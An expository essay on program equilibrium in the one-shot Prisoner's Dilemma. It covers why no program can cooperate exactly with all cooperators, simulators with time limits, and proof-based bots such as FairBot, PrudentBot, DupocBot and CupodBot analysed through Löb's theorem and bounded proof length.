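Sometimes a program's text is enough to determine how it behaves. A Turing machine with n states and two symbols has 2n instructions, each of which leads to one of the n states or to a special halt state. If no instruction leads to the halt state, the machine never halts, and a program can check this by reading the instructions. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* shows that the proportion of n-state machines with no such instruction approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%, as n grows. U could safely defect against the waiting program for any of these machines.

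The halting problem is decidable for some restricted families of machines. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) gives the example of Turing machines with two states and two letters. A designer who knew that every opponent was a waiting program for one of these machines could write a U that treats every opponent correctly.

### When every opponent is sure to answer

The reduction works only if some opponents might run forever. If every opponent halts when given U's source code, as in the sets that Duclaux and colleagues allow, we can decide whether an opponent cooperates with U by running it.

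Rice extended the theorem to functions that are defined for every input, but that version concerns the complete set of values that a function produces. No finite number of runs is guaranteed to reveal that set, whereas a single run shows what an always-halting program does when given U's source code.

Diagonal programs always halt, however, so they remain a problem for U. A separate program J can judge an opponent by running the opponent's text on U's source code. If every opponent halts, J always correctly reports whether the opponent cooperates with U. But U can't always act as J reports the opponent will, because the diagonal program reverses U's answer, not J's. If opponents may run forever, no judge that always halts can judge every opponent correctly, even if no opponent ever sees the judge's source code.

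The argument with V, the corrected version of U, also fails when every opponent halts, because it relies on K being undecidable. U still makes infinitely many errors if the allowed programs include its diagonal program and every copy of that program with added comments. Each copy runs U on its own text, comments included, and then does the opposite of what U does, so U gets every copy wrong.

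## Simulating the opponent and copying its move

The proofs so far all assume that U halts. The copying machine that Rubinstein describes need not halt, and it takes only one instruction:

```
def Copier(opp_source):
    return whatever the opponent returns when run on Copier.source
```

The machine in his Result 3 does not receive its own description, so it first locates itself in a list of all machines, as his general contrarian does.

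### When running forever counts as a move

Copier runs forever exactly when its opponent does, so if an umpire records D for any player that never answers, Copier's move always matches its opponent's. Any program that plays against Copier then earns 3 if it cooperates and 1 otherwise.

However, Copier does badly against itself. Neither copy can answer until its simulation of the other has finished, so both run forever, the umpire records mutual defection, and each owner earns 1. This outcome satisfies the rule, but the pair of Copiers is not a program equilibrium. If one owner switched to CooperateBot, the remaining Copier would simulate it, see C and cooperate, and both owners would earn 3.

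Now suppose the umpire records C for a player that never answers. Copier still matches every opponent, because if the opponent runs forever, so does Copier, and both count as cooperating. Two Copiers still run forever when they play each other, but each owner now earns 3. This pair is a program equilibrium because no program can earn more than 3 against Copier.

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rule when each player copies the other, and the umpire's default picks between them.

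The default must be the same for both players. Suppose the defaults differ, and U meets its diagonal program Y, which runs U and returns the opposite action. If U never answers, neither does Y, and the umpire records D for one and C for the other. The actions therefore differ whether or not U halts, so no program can follow the rule with unequal defaults.

Rubinstein's example is the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same action but disagree about which. If both choose a, they earn 2 and 1. If both choose b, they earn 1 and 2, and if they choose differently, they earn nothing. Matching the opponent is always the best reply, so when b is the default for both players, the copying machine makes the best reply to every opponent. Rubinstein generalises this to any two-player game in which the pair of default actions is a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma,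 the rule requires copying a cooperator even though defecting is the best reply and would earn 4.

The impossibility therefore applies to programs that must answer in finite time. Copier avoids it by leaving some matches for the umpire to decide. When Copier plays the waiting program for M and w, the umpire must know whether M ever stops on w.

### Ways around the endless simulation

In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that the naive copying program "really does just run in circles" when both players submit it. Copier would work if one player submitted it first and the other read it before choosing a program. The second player would then have a good reason to submit a program that cooperates.

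When the players submit their programs at the same time, a designer might add a line to Copier that returns C if the opponent's text is identical to its own. Two exact copies then cooperate. But if the opponent's program is the same except for an extra comment, the text check fails, and the two programs simulate each other without ever halting.

Another option is to exclude Copier, as Duclaux and colleagues do by allowing only sets of programs that all halt on one another. They consider simulation and proof closely related, since a finished simulation is a concrete proof of what the simulated program does, but they focus on proof-based programs because naive mutual simulation can go on forever. Tennenholtz, whose language has no loops, suggests giving a very low payoff to anyone who submits a program that does not always determine an action, and very high payoffs to the other players.

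*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows every program, including those that run forever. When a program never answers, the paper assigns payoffs directly instead of assigning the program an action. The program's owner gets 0. If the other program does answer, its owner gets the best payoff its action could have earned, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 3 for C and 4 for D. Fortnow also discounts for time, multiplying a player's payoff by a number slightly below 1 for every step its program takes. He suggests about 1 − 10⁻¹² for current technology. At that rate, a program that runs for a billion steps loses about 0.1% of its payoff, and one that runs for a trillion steps loses about 63%.

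Two Copiers would earn 0 each in this game, which is worse than mutual defection. Fortnow still uses simulation without a time limit in his equilibrium programs. If the opponent's text differs from the expected one, his program runs the opponent to the end and then chooses the action that hurts the opponent most. An opponent could trap this program in an endless simulation, but only by running forever itself, so it would also get 0.

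A program has reason to stall when an unfinished match is better for it than a loss. *On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments* (2020) considers contests between algorithms that read each other's code, where a program that never halts does not lose. The weaker program can then avoid losing by running forever, provided that it hides this well enough that the opponent cannot prove it will never halt.

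### Setting a deadline

Howard sets a limit in his tournament because two simulators would otherwise compute indefinitely. A simulator can also stop at random. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that certain simulators with a chance of stopping at each level halt with probability 1 against one another. The simplest remedy is the step limit of the earlier million-step simulator, written here for any N and either default:

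```
def TimedCopier(opp_source):
    run the opponent on TimedCopier.source for at most N steps
    if it has answered:
        return its answer
    else:
        return the default
```

This default is part of the program, so the game needs no umpire. Suppose N is 1,000 and the opponent ignores TimedCopier's code, counts for 1,500 steps and then returns a fixed action. TimedCopier stops simulating the opponent 500 steps before it would return that action. The table gives TimedCopier's action and payoff first.

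| What the opponent returns after 1,500 steps | TimedCopier with default D | TimedCopier with default C |
|---|---|---|
| C | D, C (4, 0): missed cooperator | C, C (3, 3) |
| D | D, D (1, 1) | C, D (0, 4): accepted exploiter |

Raising N only means that an opponent has to count for longer. Unlike the diagonal program, these opponents contain no copy of TimedCopier. To write one, a programmer only needs to know roughly how large N is. An opponent could even read N from TimedCopier's source code and count a little further.

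TimedCopier's default move determines whether an opponent can gain by running past the deadline. When the default is C, a program that idles past the deadline and then defects earns 4, more than any program can earn by answering in time. When the default is D, a program never earns more by idling. A slow defector earns 1, the same as a quick one, and a slow cooperator earns 0 instead of the 3 it would have earned by answering in time. A programmer who wants to cooperate with this version of TimedCopier therefore has an incentive to make the program fast.

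Some programs are slow for good reasons, though. An opponent might need 1,500 steps to examine TimedCopier's code properly before it cooperates, and after 1,000 steps TimedCopier cannot distinguish it from a program that is only counting.

Giving every program the same step limit doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose the limit is 10,000 steps and it takes ten steps to simulate one. The opponent may use all 10,000 steps, but a simulator can simulate fewer than 1,000 of them, because it also needs steps to read the opponent's code and return an answer.

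*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports what happened when people tried this.

The tournament had 21 entries and gave each program ten seconds per match. Several simulating programs timed the simulation and defected if the opponent took too long, which amounts to a deadline with default D. A contestant called Quinn entered a program that cooperated with CooperateBot but otherwise waited nine seconds before defecting, so that any program that simulated it twice would run out of time.

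One simulator did run out of time and scored 0, while Quinn's program scored 1. Quinn would also have scored 1 from mutual defection, so the delay lowered the opponent's score without raising Quinn's. It may even have lost Quinn points, since the same simulator cooperated with another program that defected against everyone. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, Quinn's program had the highest average score, 37.08. But the program that defected against everyone came second with 36.15, so Quinn's success was probably due more to defecting than to stalling.

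### Two simulators with different limits

Let Short be a TimedCopier with a limit of 1,000 steps, and let Long be one with a limit of 2,000. Each starts simulating the other, and the simulated program starts doing the same. Assume for now that simulating a step takes one step, and that reading the code and returning an answer take a few hundred more.

Short cannot get an answer from Long within 1,000 steps. If it did, Long would have finished before reaching its own limit, so Long must have received an answer from Short earlier. Short would then have finished before reaching its limit, so it must have received an answer from Long earlier still. Each program would have finished before the other, which is impossible.

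Short reaches its limit after, say, 1,300 steps and returns its default. Long is still simulating Short at that point, so it gets the answer and copies it. Both programs therefore play Short's default, whatever Long's default is.

This works only if the gap between the limits is large enough to cover the overhead of simulation. If simulating one step takes ten steps, Short needs more than 10,000 steps to reach its limit. Long stops after simulating 2,000 of them, and each program plays its own default. In the table, Short's action comes first.

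| Short's default | Long's default | Long sees Short's answer | Long gives up too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | C, C | C, C |
| C | D | C, C | C, D |
| D | C | D, D | D, C |
| D | D | D, D | D, D |

The results in the third column always satisfy the rule, but those in the fourth violate it whenever the defaults differ, and the program that defaults to C is then exploited. If simulation has a tenfold overhead, Long would need a limit somewhat above 10,000 to be sure of getting Short's answer.

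A higher limit lets Long predict more opponents, but it doesn't get Long cooperation from a Short that defaults to D, because Short reaches its own limit first and defects. Two TimedCopiers with the same limit both run out of time, so two copies with default D defect against each other and two copies with default C cooperate.

### Howard's hierarchy

Howard imagines a tournament in which "superior" programs run on fast computers and "inferior" ones on slow computers. A superior program always has time to work out what an inferior program will do, and it plays the same action. Howard calls this strategy of copying the opponent's upcoming move TAT-FOR-TAT, after TIT-FOR-TAT, the repeated-game strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

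Howard compares an inferior program's position to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million pounds in a box only if it predicted that the chooser would leave a second box unopened. The superior program's action depends on its prediction, so an inferior program earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, even though defecting earns more against any fixed action.

The inferior program cannot simulate the superior one. In Howard's design, it instead stores the superior program's text and compares it with the opponent's. It cooperates if the two match or if the opponent is an exact copy of itself, and it defects against everything else.

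Suppose five superior programs of one type enter a tournament with three types of inferior program, five of each, and every program plays every other once. Howard assumes that the superior programs recognise their own copies, so each superior program cooperates in all 19 of its matches and earns 57. Each inferior program earns 15 from the five superior programs, 12 from the four other programs of its own type and 10 from the ten inferior programs of other types, for a total of 37. The superior programs do best, as Howard concludes, but their advantage depends on the inferior programs' authors having known the superior programs' text in advance.

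Howard then lets programs differ in how long they simulate their opponents instead of how fast they run. Every program must eventually stop, but there is no common time limit. A program simulates its opponent for N steps, defects if the simulation has not produced a move by then, and otherwise plays TAT-FOR-TAT. This is TimedCopier with default D. Larger values of N give a hierarchy of programs, each able to predict those far enough below it.

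These programs defect against one another even though each tries to predict its opponent's move. In any match between two of them, the one with the lower time limit runs out of time and defects, and the other either copies that defection or runs out of time and defects as well, so each earns 1. If they all cooperated when they ran out of time, they would cooperate with one another, but a program that idled past the highest limit and then defected would exploit them all.

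Howard states that, however complicated a program is, another program can always predict its moves. Raising N is not always enough to do this. An opponent could recognise the standard text of TimedCopier, read the value of N, and count to N + 1 before answering. No TimedCopier written in that standard form would reach the opponent's answer, whatever the value of N. Because this opponent always halts, a program made for it can still predict its move by recognising its text and simulating it without a limit.

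The hierarchy has no top, and Howard concludes that there is no "godlike program superior to all others".

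## Cooperating only after proving that the opponent cooperates

A time limit defeats a simulator because the simulator has to repeat the opponent's computation step by step. A proof about a program can be much shorter than the program's run. If a program counts to a trillion and then returns C, a few lines are enough to prove that the loop ends and that the next instruction returns C. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues study in detail, therefore looks for a proof instead of running its opponent:

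```
def FairBot(opp_source):
    if PA proves "the opponent returns C when run on FairBot.source":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

PA is Peano Arithmetic. Its axioms are only about whole numbers, but programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can express statements about what programs do and about what PA itself proves.

FairBot is unexploitable if PA proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Without this condition, FairBot can be exploited. For example, a version of FairBot could use PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent", which is false but doesn't produce a contradiction. Its opponent could be a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and returns C when it finds one. The extra axiom implies that the search will succeed, so this FairBot cooperates. But the search never ends, so the opponent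 never returns C.

### Löb's theorem and two FairBots

When FairBot plays another FairBot, each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but the two programs cooperate. Most people expect defection, because each program seems to be waiting for the other to commit first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of the question, and none got it right at first. When Critch and colleagues later asked about 100 graduate students and faculty members, around 95% predicted defection.

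The proof uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □A stand for "PA proves A". Löb's theorem says:

If PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

The statement □A → A means that if A is provable in PA, then A is true. Anyone who trusts PA believes this for every A, but by Löb's theorem, PA proves it only when PA also proves A. For example, when A is 0 = 1, the statement amounts to saying that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

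Take two FairBots, perhaps written in different programming languages. Let A be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first".

1. PA proves □B → A and □A → B, because this is how the two programs work.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it also proves A and B separately. PA can prove this fact about itself, so it proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
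3. Steps 1 and 2 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each FairBot's condition therefore holds, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

Step 4 relies on Löb's theorem, so here is why the theorem holds. Suppose PA proves □A → A for some statement A. The same kind of self-reference that lets a program use its own text gives a sentence L equivalent to "if PA proves L, then A".

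1. If PA proves L, it also proves □L, since it can check the proof. L and □L together give A. PA can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves □L → □A.
2. PA also proves □A → A, by assumption. So it proves □L → A.
3. But □L → A is what L says, so PA proves L.
4. Since PA proves L, it also proves □L, and then A follows from step 2.

L refers to itself directly instead of containing an endless series of proofs about proofs, so there is no infinite regress. Critch and colleagues concede that the argument may not be intuitively satisfying, since L has no obvious meaning for the programs. They ask whether a proof that refers to itself as a whole could replace it.

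The argument doesn't depend on how the two FairBots are written, so they cooperate even if one program has extra spaces. They can even use different proof systems, as long as each system proves everything that PA proves. Barasz and colleagues point out that the FairBot with the false axiom still cooperates with one whose axioms include the consistency of PA, although the two systems contradict each other.

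### From unlimited search to a program that halts

A computer could not run FairBot as written above. It has to establish that no proof exists before it returns D, and it can't do this by trying one proof after another. Its search would go on forever against DefectBot. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, therefore let their agents consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a statement is provable. No computer could replace the oracle, because PA proves "M stops on w" exactly when M does stop on w, and the oracle would therefore solve the halting problem.

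A version without the "else" branch is a real program. It returns C if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise searches forever. If the opponent returns C against it, a record of the opponent's run can be turned into a proof, so the search succeeds. If the opponent doesn't return C, there is no proof to find. So, like Copier, the searcher follows the rule if an umpire records D for programs that never answer. Unlike two Copiers, two searchers cooperate, because Löb's theorem guarantees that they find a proof. But the searcher never answers against DefectBot, so it isn't a universal conditional cooperator.

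DupocBot(k) always answers, because there are only finitely many texts of at most k symbols for it to check. (Critch's 2016 paper calls this program FairBot too, with k as a subscript.)

With this limit, the argument from Löb's theorem might fail, because the proof might not fit into k symbols. Critch solved this problem by proving a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length. Let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its own copy". The proof system can prove, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true, because DupocBot(k) would find the proof and cooperate. Critch's theorem implies that the system then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

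A single proof covers all these values of k, so its length does not depend on k. Applying it to a particular k takes about log k more symbols, enough to write k down. Once k is large enough, the whole proof fits into k symbols, so both copies find it and cooperate.

The theorem also requires that the system can verify its own proofs without making them too much longer. Critch thought it reasonable to expect the length to grow only proportionally. For one specific system, Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument only needs to verify proofs that are very short compared with k. They also wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes their automated pipeline, which writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

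Critch's result also holds for programs that are written differently and have different search limits, provided that each searches somewhat further when its opponent's text is longer. If both limits are high enough, the programs cooperate. By contrast, two simulators with different time limits end up, at best, with the default move of whichever stops first.

This approach takes an enormous amount of computation. DupocBot tries candidate proofs in alphabetical order, and with an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 100^1000 texts of exactly 1,000 characters. The order doesn't affect the result, but Critch and colleagues note that if the right proof came first, both programs would cooperate in a fraction of a second.

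A proof search with a length limit will miss some cooperators because every proof that they cooperate is too long. If k is very small, DupocBot(k) defects even against CooperateBot. With a larger k, it can still defect against a cooperator whose code is convoluted enough. Critch and colleagues regard this as partly an advantage, since DupocBot rewards designers who write programs whose cooperation others can verify.

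### Cooperation that is true but unprovable

Removing the limit and giving FairBot its oracle back does not solve the problem. An opponent Z may have the same oracle and cooperate with a program exactly when PA does not prove that the program cooperates with Z.

Let p be the statement "FairBot cooperates with Z".

- FairBot cooperates with Z exactly if PA proves that Z cooperates with FairBot.
- Z cooperates with FairBot exactly if PA does not prove p.
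- So p is equivalent to □(not □p), or "it is provable that p is unprovable".

An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if p is unprovable, PA is consistent. PA can prove this implication, so if PA proved that p is unprovable, it would also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. Conversely, if PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that p is unprovable. So p is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent".

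PA is consistent, so p is false and FairBot defects. PA doesn't prove false statements, so p is unprovable and Z cooperates. FairBot earns 4 and Z earns 0. FairBot has failed to cooperate with a program that cooperates with it, even though it had unlimited time to look for a proof.

A FairBot that uses a stronger proof system can recognize some cooperators that PA misses, but not all of them. Let PA+1 be PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, let PA+2 be PA+1 with the extra axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. An opponent that cooperates exactly if PA is consistent will cooperate. PA cannot prove this, but PA+1 can, so a FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with that opponent. It fails to cooperate with an opponent that cooperates exactly if PA+1 is consistent, although a FairBot that uses PA+2 would. Barasz and colleagues mention that none of these systems can prove the consistency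 of PA+ω, which combines all their axioms. Every FairBot in the series therefore fails to cooperate with an opponent that cooperates exactly if PA+ω is consistent.

Any FairBot whose system proves only truths, including one that uses PA+2, defects against Z even though Z cooperates with it. PA+2 can prove that Z cooperates with the original FairBot, but a FairBot that uses PA+2 is a new program, and Z responds to the new program. Suppose a FairBot that uses a system S, which proves only truths, cooperates with Z. Then S proves that Z cooperates with this FairBot. PA can verify that proof, so PA proves that the FairBot cooperates. Z therefore defects, so S has proved something false, which contradicts our assumption. The FairBot must therefore defect, and Z cooperates with it.

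Z defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with DefectBot. It also cooperates with its own copy. "Z cooperates with Z" is true if and only if PA does not prove it, so it is a version of Gödel's sentence that asserts its own unprovability.

Like FairBot, Z is not a computer program when it relies on an oracle, but limiting its search makes it one. Z(m) searches for a proof of at most m symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. If DupocBot(k) cooperated with Z(m), it would have found a proof of at most k symbols that Z(m) cooperates. By the degree-16 bound, there would then be a proof, of length roughly polynomial in k, that DupocBot(k) cooperates. If m is large enough, Z(m) would find this proof and defect, contradicting what DupocBot(k) proved. So DupocBot(k) defects. Z(m) finds no proof that DupocBot(k) cooperates, because that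 is false, so it cooperates.

DupocBot(k) always halts, so we already know from its diagonal program that it fails to cooperate with some program that cooperates with it. Unlike the diagonal program, Z(m) contains no copy of DupocBot(k), and writing it requires only a rough upper bound on k.

### Why PrudentBot uses two proof systems

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot when it could exploit it. PrudentBot cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

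1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The requirement about DefectBot excludes CooperateBot, which PrudentBot therefore misses on purpose. The other requirement is enough to make PrudentBot unexploitable.

PA is too weak for PrudentBot's check that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that PA has no proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates, which implies that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot and even against its own copies. With PA+1 for the check on DefectBot, Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation in both matches.

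A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?*, a forum post, describes an opponent, here called DoubleFairBot, for which PA+1 is still too weak. DoubleFairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. It is unexploitable and cooperates with copies of itself. But proving that it defects against DefectBot requires proving that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 cannot do. PrudentBot therefore defects against it, and since DoubleFairBot is unexploitable, it defects too.

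PrudentBot and this opponent would cooperate if PrudentBot used PA+2 for the check on DefectBot. A "TripleFairBot", with one more "PA proves that", would then require PA+3. Barasz and colleagues note that using a stronger system for this check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe. But for every PA+n, there is another opponent of the same type that PrudentBot defects against. That opponent also defects, so PrudentBot is not failing to cooperate with a program that cooperates with it.

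### WaitFairBot and the failed match

WaitFairBot(K) is a FairBot that cooperates if and only if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. PA+K is consistent, so the added consistency condition never changes what WaitFairBot(K) does. But PA+K can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that WaitFairBot(K) ever cooperates.

When the original FairBot plays WaitFairBot(K), it therefore has no proof that WaitFairBot(K) cooperates, and it defects. WaitFairBot(K) also defects, because PA+K does not prove the false statement that FairBot cooperates. FairBot is therefore not defecting against a program that cooperates with it. Without the consistency condition, WaitFairBot(K) would be an ordinary FairBot that uses PA+K, and the two would cooperate.

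This match is an instance of a more general claim by Barasz and colleagues, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot reaches mutual cooperation with only finitely many WaitFairBots. A modal agent is a program whose actions depend only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts toward it and toward certain simpler modal agents. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but MIRROR is not, because it reacts to its opponent's text itself. Barasz and colleagues only sketch the proof in a footnote, explaining that the full version made the section too long.

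The sketch uses Kripke frames, a standard tool of modal logic. Here they are a sequence of hypothetical worlds, and at each step one more of the systems PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on appears consistent. In the worlds where PA+K still appears inconsistent, WaitFairBot(K) defects, just as DefectBot does. A modal agent's response to DefectBot settles on D by some world n. If K is greater than n, the agent also settles on D against WaitFairBot(K), because WaitFairBot(K) has so far behaved exactly like DefectBot.

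### Proving that another program's search failed

DupocBot can have trouble even with an opponent that cooperates with far more programs than Z does. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodTrollBot(k), which cooperates with every program except CupodBot(k), the reverse of DupocBot(k). CupodTrollBot(k) looks for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's text is identical to CupodBot(k)'s. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

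DupocBot(k) is not CupodBot(k), so CupodTrollBot(k) finds no such proof and therefore cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot(k) must prove, in at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot(k)'s search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing.

When a proof search fails, there is not always a proof of that failure that fits in k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show this with AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, so the proof system would have proved something false. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure in k symbols, the proof for this search would give a short proof that AntiBot defects, but no such proof can exist.

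CupodTrollBot's search is not self-referential in this way. Proving that two texts differ is easy, but proving that there is no short proof that they are the same is harder, because an inconsistent proof system would contain such a proof. DupocBot(k) therefore has to show that its proof system, S, has no short contradictions.

Let Con(n) be the statement that S has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer. Each Con(n) can be proved in S by writing out a check of every possible proof up to that length, but the check would be exponentially long. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that any proof of Con(n) in S needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. He also asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist, and they do, as Pudlák (2016) recounts in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026)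 explains that the proof of the lower bound uses a bounded version of Gödel's sentence, "I have no proof of length at most m".

The lower bound also gives another proof of Gödel's second theorem. If S could prove Con(n) for all n at once, the proof for any particular n would take only about log n symbols, which for large n is fewer than the n^ε that the lower bound requires.

The two bounds determine the outcome when the programs' limits are very different. In the table, both limits are large, and DupocBot's action is listed first.

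| Search limits | Can DupocBot find a proof? | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot's limit is a high enough power of CupodTrollBot's | Yes | C, C |
| The limits are equal | Unknown | C, C or D, C |
| CupodTrollBot's limit is a high enough power of DupocBot's | No | D, C |

Duclaux and colleagues prove that, when the limits are equal, a successful search by DupocBot(k) would yield a proof, in only slightly more than k symbols, that S has no contradiction of length slightly less than k. They call the question of whether such a short proof exists the bounded consistency problem, and they know of no result that settles it. Pudlák cites a sharper lower bound on proof length, proportional to n/log² n, for a proof system with a rule that makes some proofs shorter. This bound is still less than n, so it does not rule out a proof that fits within the limit. In their experiments, Duclaux and colleagues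 assume that no such proof fits, so DupocBot(k) fails to cooperate with a program that cooperates with it. They call this assumption a convention and repeat the analysis with the opposite one.

A larger search limit may not help if DupocBot uses a much weaker system than its opponent. Pudlák thinks it very plausible that a sufficiently weaker system has no polynomial-length proofs of the stronger system's Con(n). Proving this would be extremely hard, since it would also show that P ≠ NP. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) argues that, if he is right, any proof that satisfied a sceptic who accepts only a weak system would rule out only contradictions in PA that are much shorter than the proof itself.

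Adding the axiom that S is consistent to DupocBot's system would solve the problem for this opponent, because DupocBot could then prove Con(k) in about log k symbols. But CupodTrollBot could be changed to search in the stronger system too, and the question about equal limits would arise again.

The same difficulty affects the version of PrudentBot that always halts. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for bounded programs "with the right parameters", while Critch and colleagues were unsure whether existing results in logic were adequate. Duclaux and colleagues found that when all searches have the same limit k, the bounded consistency problem also affects whether PrudentBot(k) cooperates with its own copy or with DupocBot(k). The programs cooperate if the required proofs fit into k symbols; otherwise both defect, and these are failed matches.

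## Cooperating unless defection is proved, with both errors counted

DupocBot(k) defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. If we exchange C and D everywhere in its code, including in the statement it tries to prove, we get CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects:

```
def CupodBot_k(opp_source):
    if some proof of at most k symbols shows that
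       "the opponent returns D when run on CupodBot_k.source":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

CupodBot never defects against a cooperator, so its only errors are cooperating with programs that don't cooperate back. An easy example to write is an opponent that loops forever. It never returns D, so there is no proof that it does, and CupodBot(k) cooperates with it however large k is. An opponent that does return D can also get CupodBot(k) to cooperate if its code is so convoluted that every proof of its defection has more than k symbols. DupocBot rewards clear code, but CupodBot gives defectors a reason to write code that is hard to analyse, because a defector earns 4 if CupodBot finds no proof and only 1 if it finds one.

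### Why two CupodBots defect

CupodBot seems the more generous of the two designs, so one might expect two copies of it to cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe the reasoning behind this expectation. CupodBot defects against its copy only if it proves that the copy defects, which requires proving that the copy has found a proof that the original defects, and so on. Such a proof would seem to be infinitely long, so both searches should end without finding one, and both programs should cooperate by default.

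Two copies of CupodBot(k) defect against each other once k is large enough. If there is a proof of at most k symbols that CupodBot(k) defects against its copy, then it defects. The bounded version of Löb's theorem therefore implies that both defect, just as it implies that two DupocBots cooperate.

Two CupodBots with high limits defect against each other and earn 1 each. If either owner cut their bot's limit to ten, both would earn 3. CupodBot(10) cooperates with everyone, including its own copy, because its search is too short to find any proof. A CupodBot with a very high limit also cooperates with CupodBot(10), because it cannot prove the false statement that CupodBot(10) defects. Mutual defection between two CupodBots with high limits is therefore a failed match.

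Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. If each then lets the other see how it works, a prediction of defection can be self-fulfilling. The paper suggests that an institution should consider moving from policies like CupodBot's to policies like DupocBot's before revealing its inner workings.

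### Exchanging C and D in a proof

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot(k) meets CupodBot(k) and k is large, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They listed the question as an open problem because the obvious argument has a gap. The argument is that each program is the other with C and D exchanged, so they should play opposite actions, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because it is unexploitable. But exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them in the proof checker, so corresponding proofs may differ in length. If a proof system represents C by 0 and D by 1, for example, a proof that a program returns 0 might be slightly shorter than the corresponding proof that its mirror image returns 1. Because both searches stop at exactly k symbols, a difference of one symbol could let one succeed while the other fails.

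In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of Peano Arithmetic with two extra constants, c_C and c_D, which stand for the actions, and this axiom:

(c_C = 0 and c_D = 1) or (c_C = 1 and c_D = 0).

The axiom makes one action 0 and the other 1 without specifying which is which. The system also includes the axiom with the two constants exchanged. This version means the same thing, but deriving it from the original would add steps to a proof. The length of a proof is its number of symbols, each counted as one.

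Now take any proof in this system and exchange c_C and c_D throughout. The result is still a proof, for three reasons:

- The rules of logic work the same way whichever constants appear.
- The axioms of Peano Arithmetic do not mention the two constants.
- The exchange turns each version of the extra axiom into the other.

The new proof has the same number of symbols as the old one, so a statement has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if the exchanged statement does.

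To apply this to programs, the exchange must also turn statements about DupocBot into statements about CupodBot. In arithmetic, programs are coded as numbers, and an ordinary numeral for DupocBot(k) contains neither c_C nor c_D, so it would still refer to DupocBot(k) after the exchange. Duclaux and colleagues therefore use a single number for both programs, with instructions for filling in the actions. DupocBot's name has c_C in some places and c_D in others, and CupodBot's name is the same expression with the constants exchanged.

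When the two programs meet, they look for proofs of these statements:

- DupocBot(k): "CupodBot(k) returns C against DupocBot(k)."
- CupodBot(k): "DupocBot(k) returns D against CupodBot(k)."

Exchanging C and D turns each statement into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot cooperates. This is impossible because the system proves only true statements. So both searches fail, DupocBot returns its default, D, and CupodBot returns its default, C.

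The result holds for every k because the argument doesn't depend on any particular proof fitting within the limit. The result also settles the open problem for this proof system. In a system without the symmetry, one search might still succeed where the other fails.

Lean has checked the proof. Language models wrote most of the formalization's 159,000 lines, but all its results depend on ten definitions, which a reader can inspect. An earlier Lean formalization, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covers nine programs, and its automated pipeline reproved 40 of their 45 outcomes.

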